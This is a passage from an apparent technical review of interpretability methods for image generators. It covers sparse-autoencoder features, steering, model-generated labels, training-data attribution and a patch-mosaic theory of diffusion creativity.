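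Attention heatmaps are more likely to transfer to autoregressive image models, because these are usually transformers that use attention to relate parts of the image to words in the prompt. Computing the heatmaps would require the model's weights, and the objection about causes would still apply. Helbling and colleagues ran all their experiments on Flux.

Of the methods here, only prompt perturbation already works on a closed system. If a service doesn't let users fix the random numbers, they have to average over several pictures for each prompt. If the service also rewrites prompts before generating, the results reflect the rewriting as well as the image model.

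## Breaking activations into named features

GANSpace uses principal component analysis, which can find at most 512 directions in a list of 512 numbers, all at right angles to one another. If a layer stores more features than it has units, the features need more directions than this method can find, and those directions can't all be at right angles. Researchers look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train on the activations of an already trained model.

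An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x, typically a list of a thousand or so numbers, into a code z, which is usually much longer. The decoder turns the code back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of the table W_dec is one direction in the layer's activation space, and all the columns together form the dictionary. Each number in z gives the strength of one direction. Training adjusts both tables and the constants b_enc and b_dec to minimise

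L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second adds up the strengths in z, which penalizes using many directions at once. λ sets the balance between the two.

Some versions replace this penalty. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each direction and is trained with a fixed penalty for each direction it uses. None of these formulas specifies which concept a direction should represent, such as a door or a face, so researchers have to work that out afterwards.

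### One activation as two directions

Suppose a layer has two units, and its SAE has learned three directions, which researchers have named "fur" (1, 0), "wheel" (0.6, 0.8) and "sky" (0, 1). The constants are zero. For one patch of an image, the activation is (2.2, 1.6).

| Direction | Encoder weights | Weighted sum | Strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 1 |
| Wheel | (0, 1.25) | 2 | 2 |
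| Sky | (−1.33, 1) | −1.33 | 0 |

The decoder adds 1 × (1, 0) and 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (2.2, 1.6). The first unit's activation of 2.2 therefore combined 1 from fur and 1.2 from the wheel. To steer the model towards wheels, a researcher adds a multiple of (0.6, 0.8) to the activation and runs the later layers on the result.

The same activation also equals 2.2 × fur plus 1.6 × sky. Both versions are exact and use two directions, but the strengths add up to 3 for fur and wheel and 3.8 for fur and sky. With λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.30 and 0.38, so training favours fur and wheel. The lower loss is a reason to prefer that description, but it doesn't prove that the network uses it.

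The penalty also makes the strengths slightly too low. The loss is lowest when fur is at about 0.97 and the wheel at about 1.97, because lowering the strengths this far reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this because their training doesn't penalize the size of a strength.

### Whales and warships in an image encoder

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on three image encoders: DINOv2, CLIP and a ResNet. Image encoders are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. The researchers trained the SAEs on the lists that summarise whole images, using 1.2 million ImageNet photographs.

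To score the features without asking people, they used WordNet, a tree of concepts that includes all 1,000 ImageNet categories. For each feature, they found the smallest WordNet group containing every category that activated it, then computed the feature's coverage, which is the share of the group's categories that activated it. If three categories activate a feature and the smallest group containing them has four, the feature's coverage is 0.75.

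Across all 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 SAE features had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the encoder's 61,440 ordinary units. A feature that responds to a single category gets full coverage automatically, so the best evidence comes from layer 36, where 90 features each covered a complete group of several categories, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments.

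These make up only about one in a thousand features overall, partly because the image summaries in DINOv2's early layers contain very little information. Other features may still have a meaning that doesn't match WordNet's groups, such as a colour.

Olson and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the SAE codes of the last layer and compared them with classifiers trained on the layer's original activations. The codes raised accuracy in only 7 of 15 comparisons, although the paper presents the result as a gain on unfamiliar kinds of image. For DINOv2, accuracy on a collection of difficult photographs rose from 58.2% to 61.8%, but accuracy on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions fell from 75.2% to 66.3%. For the ResNet, accuracy fell on all five collections. The SAEs find some meaningful groups, but they lose information that matters for some images.

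### Flux 1 and dictionaries made of examples

*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) studies FLUX.1 Schnell, a 12-billion-parameter diffusion transformer that can make an image in one step. The paper mainly uses the activations after layer 18, about halfway through the model.

At first, more than 99% of the dictionary's features never activated. Most of the variation in the layer lay along a few dozen directions, and the SAE could explain over 60% of it with a small number of features. Rescaling the activations so that every principal component varied equally left fewer than 30% of the features inactive.

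The SAE was compared with Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA), which builds its dictionary from actual activations. ITDA goes through the training data and adds an activation to the dictionary whenever the existing entries reconstruct it badly. It has no encoder, so it describes a new activation by searching for a few entries whose weighted sum comes close to it. Building the dictionary takes minutes, and a researcher can trace every entry back to the image patch it came from.

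The SAE in the interpretability test had 64,000 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that handles images and text, received the pictures that activated a feature most, with the active regions painted blue, and generated a description of what they had in common. It then scored individual pictures from 0 to 1 on how well the description matched the blue region.

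SAE and ITDA features scored about equally well. Single neurons generally scored lower, although several scored very high. Shabalin and colleagues show the distribution of scores but give no averages, so it is hard to say how much better the features did than single neurons. ITDA reconstructed the activations better than SAEs with dictionaries of similar size.

Manual inspection of examples revealed a difference that the scores had missed. ITDA features mostly represented colours, textures and regions, while SAE features more often represented objects such as hats and faces. A designer who wants to remove a hat would have little use for a feature labelled "blue area", even if the label is accurate.

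Adding an SAE direction to part of the picture often produced what its label described, but an "anime style" feature that changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" had no effect for "A person". The team added the directions in only the first five of seven steps because steering in every step caused visible flaws. Subtracting a direction sometimes worked, but only for removing small details.

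### A dictionary for a sequence of steps

The Flux dictionary was trained on activations from images generated in a single step. In a model that takes 50 steps, the same layer produces 50 activations for each position, and a dictionary trained on single activations doesn't capture how they are related. Researchers can train a separate SAE for each step, as Tinaz and colleagues did, but this doesn't show which feature at step 40 continues a given feature at step 10. If they use one dictionary for all steps, they can follow a feature, but most of what the feature registers at a late step has carried over from earlier steps.

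A third option is to join the activations from all steps into one long list and train an SAE on that. Each feature then describes a whole sequence. But suppose a necklace appears at the third of six recorded steps and stays, so the activation along some direction is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. The SAE needs a feature that spans the last four steps, and the shape of that feature mostly reflects the necklace's continued presence.

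Yeung and colleagues therefore remove whatever the previous step already predicts. For each pair of neighbouring recorded steps, they fit a linear prediction and keep the remainder:

r_i = a_i − (W_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

Here a_i is the activation at recorded step i. If the prediction for the necklace is "same as before", the remainders are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. They train one SAE on the first activation and all the later remainders, and can convert each feature back into a sequence of ordinary activations.

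They applied this to the cross-attention layer in the middle of Stable Diffusion 1.5, recording six of the 50 steps for 50,000 images. The linear predictions alone explained 67% of the variance in the later activations. In the new SAE, 64% of the 3,840 features underwent at least 60% of their change in a single transition between steps, compared with 4% in an SAE trained on the unprocessed sequences. The new SAE reconstructed the activations themselves less well, explaining 47% of their variance, compared with 58% for the other SAE.

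The scoring concerned timing and not meaning. Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt at one of four known steps and tried to recover the step from the change in the SAE's code:

| Dictionary | Correct step (chance 25%) | Follows a feature across steps |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE on unprocessed sequences | 31% | Yes |
| One dictionary shared by all steps | 35% | Yes |
| One SAE on remainders | 45% | Yes |
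| Separate SAE for each step, on remainders | 63% | No |

Early switches change the picture more than late ones, so the size of the change is a clue to when the switch happened. When the researchers removed this clue, the SAE on unprocessed sequences fell to 27%, while the SAE on remainders rose to 54%. In a diffusion transformer, the new method also beat a shared dictionary that receives the step number as an extra input. With five features, it scored 62% to the dictionary's 54%, where chance was 33%. But most of that advantage came from the size of the change, and without it the two methods scored the same.

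These features are still hard to name. Of eight selected features that act late in the process, only one had top images that shared an object, necklaces on display busts. A classifier given only five selected features also did little better than chance at identifying what kind of edit a new prompt made. Late steps mostly settle fine texture, so their features may have no everyday names.

### Searching a dictionary by text

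A dictionary of clear features is of little use to a designer who has to look through 18,432 of them to find "red dress". D-Scope, a method by Xu and colleagues, finds the feature without written labels. For each feature, it collects the 64 image patches that activate the feature most, each from a different picture. SigLIP 2, a model that places images and texts in a common space, turns each patch into a list of numbers. D-Scope averages these lists, giving more weight to stronger activations, and picks the feature whose average is closest to the user's text in that space.

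A search for "red dress" may find a feature for dresses in general. D-Scope can therefore subtract the text "dress" from "red dress" before searching, which leaves mostly the colour. The user can check the result by looking at the patches.

Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs on five layers of two small generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, which both make a picture in one step. They counted how many features in a sample were active in at least 64 of 1,000 images. For each of those features, they used the vision model DINOv3 to measure how similar its top patches were, with 1 meaning identical.

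In TopK SAEs that started from the average activation, typically 75% of features had enough examples to be scored, and the typical similarity was 0.225. JumpReLU SAEs with the same starting point had a slightly higher similarity, 0.234, but only 6% of their features had enough examples. An average over the scored features may therefore look good because it excludes most of the dictionary.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee interpretable features either. One SAE on an early layer of Nitro-1-PixArt explained 99.97% of the variance, but only 0.5% of its sampled features had enough examples.

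The steering test used layer 14, 100 target concepts and 1,000 cases, such as turning a wooden chair into a metal one. The program added a single feature's direction within the object's outline, and SigLIP 2 measured how much closer that region came to the target text. The table gives this increase multiplied by 1,000, and the single-feature rows are averages over 15 dictionaries. SANA is the model that SANA-Sprint imitates in one step.

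| Change to the generation | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | 37.9 | 36.4 | 39.3 |
| Direction computed from two pictures | 38.8 | 29.0 | 34.8 |
| One feature, found by subtracting texts | 30.6 | 19.9 | 28.4 |
| One feature, found by the full text | 21.8 | 17.9 | 19.8 |

Subtracting texts gave better results with every dictionary. On SANA-Sprint, a new prompt changed the rest of the picture more than twice as much as any of the features did, which is a practical reason to steer with features. Steering more strongly didn't always help: in one example with a red dress, doubling the strength brought the dress no closer to the target but nearly doubled the change outside the dress.

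The method's scores are probably somewhat too high. The program tried several strengths for each case and kept the highest-scoring one, although it did the same for the direction computed from two pictures. SigLIP 2 also both chose the feature and measured its success, so an error in how it recognizes a "metal chair" would affect both the choice and the measurement.

### Different runs, different features

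If the features are real parts of the network, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them again. Paulo and Belrose, cited by Xu and colleagues, found that SAEs can learn different features when training starts from different random numbers. Xu and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and Yeung and colleagues trained one model per variant, so neither study shows how many of its features would reappear in a second run.

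The objection is serious for anyone who wants a list of the network's parts. In the example with two units, one dictionary might break a patch into fur and wheel and another into fur and sky, and both would reconstruct it perfectly. One test is to train several SAEs, match their most similar directions, and trust only the features that recur across them. But even those features could recur because all the SAEs were trained with the same penalty.

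Whether another SAE would have found a given direction matters less for steering. If adding the direction turns a wooden table into a metal one, that effect is real either way.

### Split and absorbed features

A feature can also split into several narrower ones when the dictionary is larger. A small dictionary might have one feature for dogs, while a larger one has separate features for poodles and terriers. Neither dictionary is wrong, but the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on the network.

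Absorption is more misleading, because it leaves a feature with a sensible name but hidden exceptions. Suppose that the direction (1, 0) represents "dog" and (0, 1) represents what distinguishes poodles. A poodle's activation is then (1, 1). The penalty is 2 for describing it with both directions, but only 1.41 for using one combined poodle direction, (0.71, 0.71). Training therefore favours the combined direction, and the "dog" feature does not activate for poodles. A researcher who looks only at the feature's top images sees dogs of other breeds and has no reason to suspect that it excludes poodles.

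Chanin and colleagues studied splitting and absorption in language models. One response is the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries so that the features form a hierarchy from general to specific. The WordNet measure could help detect absorption in image models, because a dog feature that misses one breed gets a coverage below 1. But a feature that never represented the whole group would also get a coverage below 1, so a researcher would still have to check whether a more specific feature is active in the missing cases.

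### Steering without a dictionary

Researchers can steer a picture towards a known target without an SAE. They generate one picture with the original prompt and one with the target prompt, subtract the first picture's average activations in the edited region from the second's, and add the difference to the model's activations. Yeung and colleagues compared this method with nine kinds of dictionary on 296 pairs of prompts, allowing each method to change the picture by the same amount. At the larger of the two amounts tested, their own SAE improved the match with the target text by 0.337 and the plain difference improved it by 0.319. Each figure was uncertain by about ±0.15, so the test found no clear benefit from the dictionary.

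In the D-Scope experiments, the direction computed from two pictures did better than single features. The best dictionary reached 86% of the direction's effect on SANA-Sprint and SANA, and 78% on Nitro-1-PixArt. Xu and colleagues also cite AxBench, a comparison on language models in which the SAE methods steered worse than prompting and simple baselines.

One reply is that researchers have been choosing the wrong features. Arad and colleagues distinguish features that respond to a concept in the input from those that produce it in the output, and report better steering in language models when they select features by their effect on the output. This distinction fits the "anime style" feature in Flux, which responded to anime but could not give an ordinary person an anime style.

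The other reply is that the plain difference needs a target picture, so someone has to know beforehand what to look for, whereas D-Scope needs only a text and its stored patches. I find this fairly convincing for exploration, where an SAE may reveal a feature nobody would have thought to look for. For a designer who already knows that the table should be metal, the evidence favours the plain difference, which is simpler.

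### Labels that no person has checked

A large dictionary has too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers use other models for much of the naming. In the Flux study, Gemini both wrote the labels and graded them. If it tends to mislabel bright circular areas as faces, it can repeat the mistake when grading and give the wrong label a high score. The test also used the pictures that activate a feature most, so it provides little evidence about weaker activations, the same problem as with the "sofa" unit that responded mostly to ceilings.

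Shabalin and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline may pick up simple characteristics such as colour. They cite Heap and colleagues, who reported that SAEs can find interpretable features even in randomly initialised transformers. That suggests a check like the one Adebayo and colleagues used for heatmaps, which would involve randomising the generator's weights, training a new SAE and running the same labelling program. If the labels score just as well, they describe patterns in the pictures rather than anything the generator has learned.

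Steering is another way to check a feature's label, because if the label is wrong, amplifying the feature should change the picture in a way the label doesn't describe. Olson and colleagues trained an SAE on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion and amplified one feature at a time. The model Qwen2.5-VL compared four pictures with and without the change and labeled the difference with words such as "elderly" or "neon". CLIP then scored how well other steered pictures matched the prompt alone and the prompt with the label added.

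Adding the label raised the score from 0.216 to 0.228 on average over 100 pairs of prompts and labels. The increase is statistically clear but weak evidence, because the comparison has no score for the unsteered pictures with the label added, and those might have gained just as much. The unsteered pictures scored 0.264 against the original prompt, so steering also moved the pictures away from what the user asked for.

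The method did worse on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer model that combines three text encoders. Olson and colleagues found this model much harder to steer, and many of its features had no clear meaning. For any model, an SAE on a text encoder can explain only how the model represents the prompt.

### Choosing the concepts before training

Researchers can avoid the naming problem by fixing the names first. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, listed concepts such as "blond hair", "on horseback" and "holding a coffee", and wrote 1,500 prompts that combined them. Each concept gets ten numbers of its own in the code. For a given prompt, the numbers of all absent concepts are zero, and those of the present ones have the same values in every prompt. Training finds these values and a decoder W that together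 minimise

L = ‖X − W σ(Y)‖

The columns of X are the encoded prompts of Stable Diffusion 3.5, Y holds the codes, and σ is a function such as ReLU. The list of concepts already determines which numbers are zero, so the method uses no encoder and no penalty on the strengths. Training took about 12 minutes on one graphics processor.

To edit a picture, the program replaces one concept's ten numbers with another's, decodes the result and gives it to the image generator in place of the encoded prompt. The researchers changed brown hair to blond in combinations that were missing from the training prompts. They checked more than 50 pictures themselves and found the hair colour right in all of them, but they say hair colour may be an easy case.

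The method loses information by design. Two prompts with the same listed concepts have identical codes, so the decoder gives them the same encoding even if their other words differ. El Harzli and colleagues also saw edits change parts of the picture that were meant to stay the same. They did not measure image quality and don't claim to match the best editing methods. The method also can't discover features that aren't on its list of concepts.

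A concept bottleneck generator is an image model with the feature names built in. One of its layers must output a value for each listed concept, such as "door" or "smiling", and training penalises wrong values as well as unrealistic pictures. If the later layers received only these values, pictures would lose quality or variety, because 40 concepts cannot specify the position of every window or the grain of every stone.

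Designers can let additional, unnamed numbers through to preserve such details. Image quality should then suffer less, but the unnamed numbers may also carry information about doors. If they do, setting "door" to zero would not remove every door. A designer can find out how many remain by generating the same pictures with the concept on and off and counting the doors in each set.

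## Tracing a generated image to its training images

A door in a generated church depends on the network's activations, which depend on its weights, which in turn depend on the photographs in the training set. Another way to explain the door is therefore to find the training photographs that influenced it. Artists who want credit or payment for their work have a practical interest in knowing which images influenced the output.

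Researchers usually define the question by leave-one-out: how would this image change if one training image had been absent? As a formula,

Δ_i = V(x, θ₋ᵢ) − V(x, θ)

Here x is the generated image, θ is the model's weights after training on the whole collection, and θ₋ᵢ is the weights after training without image i. V is a quantity measured on x, often the denoising loss, which is the error in the model's estimates of noise added to x. If the loss is higher without image i, that image helped the model to represent x.

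V can also be the visible difference between the pictures that the two models make from the same prompt and starting noise. This comparison works because of seed consistency. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2024) cites the finding that two diffusion models trained independently on the same data make nearly the same picture from the same noise.

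Seed consistency also suggests that a single training image seldom matters much. According to *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026), two models given the same seed can produce nearly identical images even when they were trained on separate parts of a collection. If the second model generates the same church without training on any of the first model's photographs, none of those photographs was indispensable. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that, for linear denoisers, the difference between two such models shrinks as the collection grows. A 2026 paper by Dai and Gifford, cited in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026), states a similar conclusion in its title, "Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable".

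Leave-one-out also has the same weakness as occlusion in the four-pixel network, where covering one edge had little effect because a backup edge took over. If a collection contains two copies of a photograph, removing just one barely changes the generated picture, even if the picture depends heavily on having at least one copy.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

MS-COCO, which researchers often use for these tests, has 118,287 captioned photographs. A full leave-one-out analysis would require training one new model for each photograph, which would take more than 13 years if each model took an hour. To catch duplicates, researchers would have to test every group of photographs, which would require 2 to the power of 118,287 models.

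Influence functions replace the retraining with a calculation:

1. Compute g_i, the gradient of the loss on training image i with respect to every weight.
2. Multiply it by the inverse of H, a table of second derivatives that describes how the total loss curves around the trained weights. The result approximates how the weights would shift without image i.
3. Multiply the shift by g_x, the gradient of V for the generated image, to estimate how V would change.

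Apart from the sign and a scaling factor, the influence of image i is g_xᵀ H⁻¹ g_i.

Suppose a model has one weight and outputs it as the brightness of every picture. Its three training images have brightness 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and training minimises half the sum of squared errors, so the weight becomes their average, 0.5. Retraining without the brightest image would give 0.3. The gradient for that image is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and H, the second derivative of the loss, is 3, so the influence function predicts a shift of about −0.13, to 0.37. The direction is right, but the shift is a third too small because H still includes the removed image. With 100,000 images, this error would be negligible.

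Influence functions have worse problems in deep networks. *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that they assume the weights are at the minimum of a strictly convex loss, a bowl-shaped function with one lowest point. It also cites evidence that the estimates become unreliable when a deep network's settings change. H has one entry for each pair of weights, or 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights, so any program has to approximate it. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) improves the approximation and recommends the method for exploring a model's behaviour, but not yet for questions that need accurate numbers, such as copyright infringement.

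TRAK, a method first designed for classifiers, makes the calculation smaller. It multiplies each gradient by a table of random numbers, which gives a much shorter list φ. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) gives its score as

score_i = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z_i) r_i

Each row of Φ is the short list for one training image, and ΦᵀΦ replaces H. The number r_i reflects the model's remaining error on training image z_i. The random table distorts the gradients somewhat, and the program still has to compute a gradient for every training image.

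D-TRAK adapts this to diffusion models and takes the gradient of the squared size of the network's output instead of the denoising loss. This works better, but *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced D-TRAK, says it is hard to give a satisfactory theoretical reason.

### Unlearning the generated image

Wang and colleagues reverse the roles. They make the model forget the generated image, then check which training images it has forgotten along with it. For a generated image x, they first change the weights to

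θ′ = θ + (α/N) F⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

This step raises the loss L on x. N is the number of training images, α sets the size of the step, and F estimates how strongly each weight affects the loss on the training collection. Dividing by F protects the weights that matter for everything else. Only the weights that produce the keys and values in the cross-attention layers change. The score of a training image z_i is the increase in its own loss:

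score_i = L(z_i, θ′) − L(z_i, θ)

If V is the loss, the influence formula gives the same number when the generated image and the training image are swapped. The reversed approach needs only one round of unlearning per generated image, while the direct approach would need one for every training image.

When Wang and colleagues left out the protection by F, removing the images that the method selected had no more effect than removing random ones.

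### Retraining without the selected images

To test a method, researchers remove the images that it ranks highest, train a new model from scratch and check how well the new model can still produce the picture. Wang and colleagues did this for 110 generated pictures and a model trained on MS-COCO. In 2025, the same group repeated the comparison with more methods and measured the time each needs per picture. That study, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, reports these results:

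| How the images were chosen | Loss increase, 500 removed (× 1,000) | Loss increase, 4,000 removed (× 1,000) | Pixel change, 4,000 removed (× 100) | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.51 | 3.47 | 4.05 | – |
| Similarity in DINO, an image encoder | 4.76 | 8.06 | 5.88 | 0.01 seconds |
| TRAK | 5.18 | 7.05 | 4.75 | 3.8 minutes |
| D-TRAK | 5.44 | 9.59 | 7.82 | 47 seconds |
| Unlearning (2024) | 5.57 | 9.78 | 6.07 | 2.3 hours |
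| Unlearning with a better estimate of F | 5.83 | 10.70 | 7.54 | 2.3 hours |

Removing random images raises the loss by about the same amount whether 500 or 4,000 are removed, so the increase probably comes from the retraining itself. All the other methods find images that matter more than random ones. The improved unlearning method produces the largest loss increase, while D-TRAK produces the largest pixel change, though its lead is within the margin of error.

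Plain similarity does surprisingly well, and it beats TRAK on both measures when 4,000 images are removed. One reason may be that 4,000 images are 3.4% of the collection, so a method could do well on a picture of a bus by removing most photographs of buses, without finding the few that especially influenced that picture.

Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) object in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* that a change in loss need not mean a change in the picture. Their method, TID, estimates how much the network's denoising output for noisy versions of the generated picture would change if a training image were missing. It uses the same noise for the generated picture and the training images. With separate noise for each, its accuracy fell by 9%.

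They trained small diffusion transformers on three image collections. For each generated picture in a set, they removed the top-ranked 2% of training images, then retrained once with all of these images removed and generated the pictures again from the same noise. Each score below is the average of four measures of visual similarity. A score of 0.5 means the pictures changed no more than after random removal, and 1 means the two kinds of removal can be told apart perfectly.

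| Method | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ArtBench-10 (paintings) | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO similarity | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

MUCS is an improved unlearning method from *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026). TIDE is a small network that learns to predict TID's rankings from the diffusion model's activations. It takes milliseconds per image, less time than generating the image.

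On MS-COCO, the only one of the three collections with text prompts, the differences are small, and similarity alone scores slightly higher than D-TRAK. The shared retraining also makes the results less specific, because a picture may change due to the removal of images chosen for another picture.

### Large text-to-image models

This test takes too much computation to run on a model like Stable Diffusion, so the evidence for large models is weaker. The unlearning method takes about two hours to score 100,000 training images. At that rate, scoring the 400 million images in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images from the web, would take about eleven months per generated image.

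Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a fast search on the results of the slow unlearning method. For each of 5,000 pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4, they retrieved the 100,000 most similar images from LAION-400M and used unlearning to rank a random fifth of them by influence. They then trained a small network to place the most influential images closest to the generated picture. On new pictures, the network's rankings matched those from unlearning more closely than rankings based on ordinary image and text features did.

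This experiment measures only agreement with the unlearning method. If that method is wrong about Stable Diffusion, the fast search repeats its errors, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. On MS-COCO, the fast search did well with image features alone, but on Stable Diffusion it needed the captions. Wang and colleagues conclude that unlearning tends to give high scores to images whose captions resemble the prompt. The captions may really have that much influence, but it is also possible that the unlearning method is less accurate at Stable Diffusion's scale.

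A different test of large models uses cases where some of the influential training images are known. If someone fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on a few pictures of one object or by one artist, the pictures it then generates certainly depend on those examples. In their 2024 study, Wang and colleagues hid the examples among 100,000 LAION images and tried to find them for 400 generated pictures. Unlearning did about as well as specially trained image features for objects, and much better for artists' styles. It also beat D-TRAK. But a few examples in a final round of training probably leave a much clearer trace than they would among 400 million others.

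All these methods need the model's weights and its training images, so an outsider can't apply them to the leading closed generators.

### Separate sources for subject and style

A generated watercolour of a dog may depend on photographs for its subject and paintings for its style, but a single score per training image combines the two influences. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) separates them by giving some groups of the model's weights more importance than others when calculating the scores. For a watercolour of the Pokémon character Eevee in a bamboo forest, generated by a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model, the method retrieves separate training images for the subject, the style and the background.

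*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares activations instead. At each of several denoising steps, the method runs the network twice on the same unfinished image, using conditions that differ in one property, such as "red triangle" and "red circle", and records the difference in activations. It does this for the generated image and every training image, then looks for training images whose differences change similarly from step to step.

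They trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, and had it draw red triangles, which it had never seen. On average, 92% of the ten training images that the method ranked highest for shape were triangles, compared with 34% for TRAK. But this score measures whether the training images have the same shape as the generated image, so a program that recognised triangles would do just as well without measuring influence.

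### Explaining a whole generator with examples

Examples can also describe what a generator does in general. *PXGen* (Huang, Weng and Yang, 2025) starts with images chosen by the user, called anchors, which need not come from the training data. It compares each anchor with the model in two ways and sorts the anchors into groups.

In their main example, they trained a variational autoencoder on 4,000 handwritten zeros and used about 56,000 other handwritten digits as anchors. The first measure is the distance between the encoder's code for an anchor and the codes that the model normally draws at random. The second is the squared error between the anchor and its rebuilt copy. The limits are the highest values among the model's own pictures.

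| | Small copying error | Large copying error |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical code** | Represents what the model can draw | "Model delusion" |
| **Unusual code** | "Aligned conception" | Foreign to the model |

For example, a 6 that gets a typical code but comes out looking like a 0 belongs to the "model delusion" group. Some 1s get unusual codes but come out as recognisable 1s, even though the model never saw a 1 in training. Because each group can contain thousands of anchors, the program shows only a few, either those that differ most from one another or those at the centres of clusters.

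Huang and colleagues tested whether the representative group is in fact representative. They used the training images as anchors, retrained the model on the representative ones alone, and compared its pictures with the original model's. The retrained model's pictures were closer to the original's than when the same number of training images was removed at random or by the scores of VAE-TracIn, an older method that follows gradients during training. They report these results only as plots for simple images.

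PXGen treats the model as a black box, and Huang and colleagues expect it to work for GANs and diffusion models too. But their first measure needs an encoder, which a GAN doesn't have, so a user would have to find a code for each anchor by inversion. A large copying error could then come from a failed inversion rather than the generator.

### What a list of similar images proves

A list of similar training images proves that the collection contains such images. A match down to arbitrary details, such as the position of every cloud, is strong evidence that the model reproduced a training image. Ordinary similarity is much weaker evidence, because two pictures of red buses look alike whether or not one influenced the other. Even anchors from outside the training set can look very similar to a generated picture, although the model cannot have learned from them.

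The retraining tests show that similar images, as a group, tend to matter more than random ones, but not that any particular image on the list does. Liu and colleagues warn that even scores designed to estimate influence don't, on their own, establish copying or a right to payment.

Identifying an influential training image also doesn't show how the network used it. To explain that, we would need a rule that leads from the training images to the generated picture.

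### A theory that predicts individual pictures

Kamb and Ganguli (2024) found such a rule for small convolutional diffusion models in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. Their starting puzzle is that a model which met its training objective perfectly could never produce a new image. For a finite training set, such a model would estimate the clean image as a weighted average of all the training images, with more weight on those that the unfinished image could plausibly be a noisy version of. As the noise falls, one weight grows until it outweighs all the others, and the result is an exact copy of a training image.

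Real models do draw new pictures, so they must miss the objective in some useful way. Kamb and Ganguli attribute this to two properties of convolutional networks. The first is locality: the output at a pixel depends only on a patch of the image around it. The second is equivariance: the network applies the same filters everywhere, so the calculation doesn't depend on where the pixel is. They then derive the best denoiser that has both properties. It estimates the clean value of a pixel as

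Σ_p w_p c_p, with w_p proportional to exp(−‖u − √a p‖² / (2(1 − a)))

Here u is the patch of the unfinished image around the pixel, p is a patch from any position in any training image, and c_p is the pixel at the centre of p. As before, a rises from almost 0 to 1 during denoising. The weights w_p sum to 1.

Their simplest example has two training images, one all black (−1) and one all white (+1), and uses patches of 3 by 3 pixels. Suppose a is 0.5 and the nine noisy values in the patch centred on a pixel add up to 0.5. The white patch then gets a weight of 0.80 and the black patch 0.20, so the estimate for that pixel is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The next step makes the pixel lighter, which also raises the sum for its neighbours. Far away, another pixel may turn black by the same process.

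In the finished picture, every pixel has the majority colour of the 3 by 3 patch centred on it. Vertical stripes two pixels wide meet this condition, because six of the nine pixels in each patch share the centre pixel's colour, but stripes one pixel wide don't. Two training images can therefore lead to an enormous number of new pictures, which Kamb and Ganguli call patch mosaics.

### How well the theory matches trained networks

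Kamb and Ganguli take only the patch size from the trained networks. They found that it shrinks during denoising, from a large part of the image to less than about five pixels across. This fits with how diffusion models settle layout first and texture last. It also explains why networks trained on pictures of clothes sometimes draw trousers with three legs. Late in denoising, the calculation at one leg doesn't include the others, so it can't limit the number of legs.

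To test the theory, they gave the same starting noise to the formula and to a trained network and compared the two pictures pixel by pixel. The table shows the median r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction:

| Training images | ResNet | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Clothes (FashionMNIST) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Faces (CelebA, 32 by 32 pixels) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

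For the U-Net trained on faces, the best-fitting version of the theory drops equivariance and takes patches only from the same position in the training images. The U-Net can detect a pixel's position from the edges of the picture, which is informative for faces because eyes and mouths are always in similar places. For the other networks, the theory includes a smaller correction near the edges.

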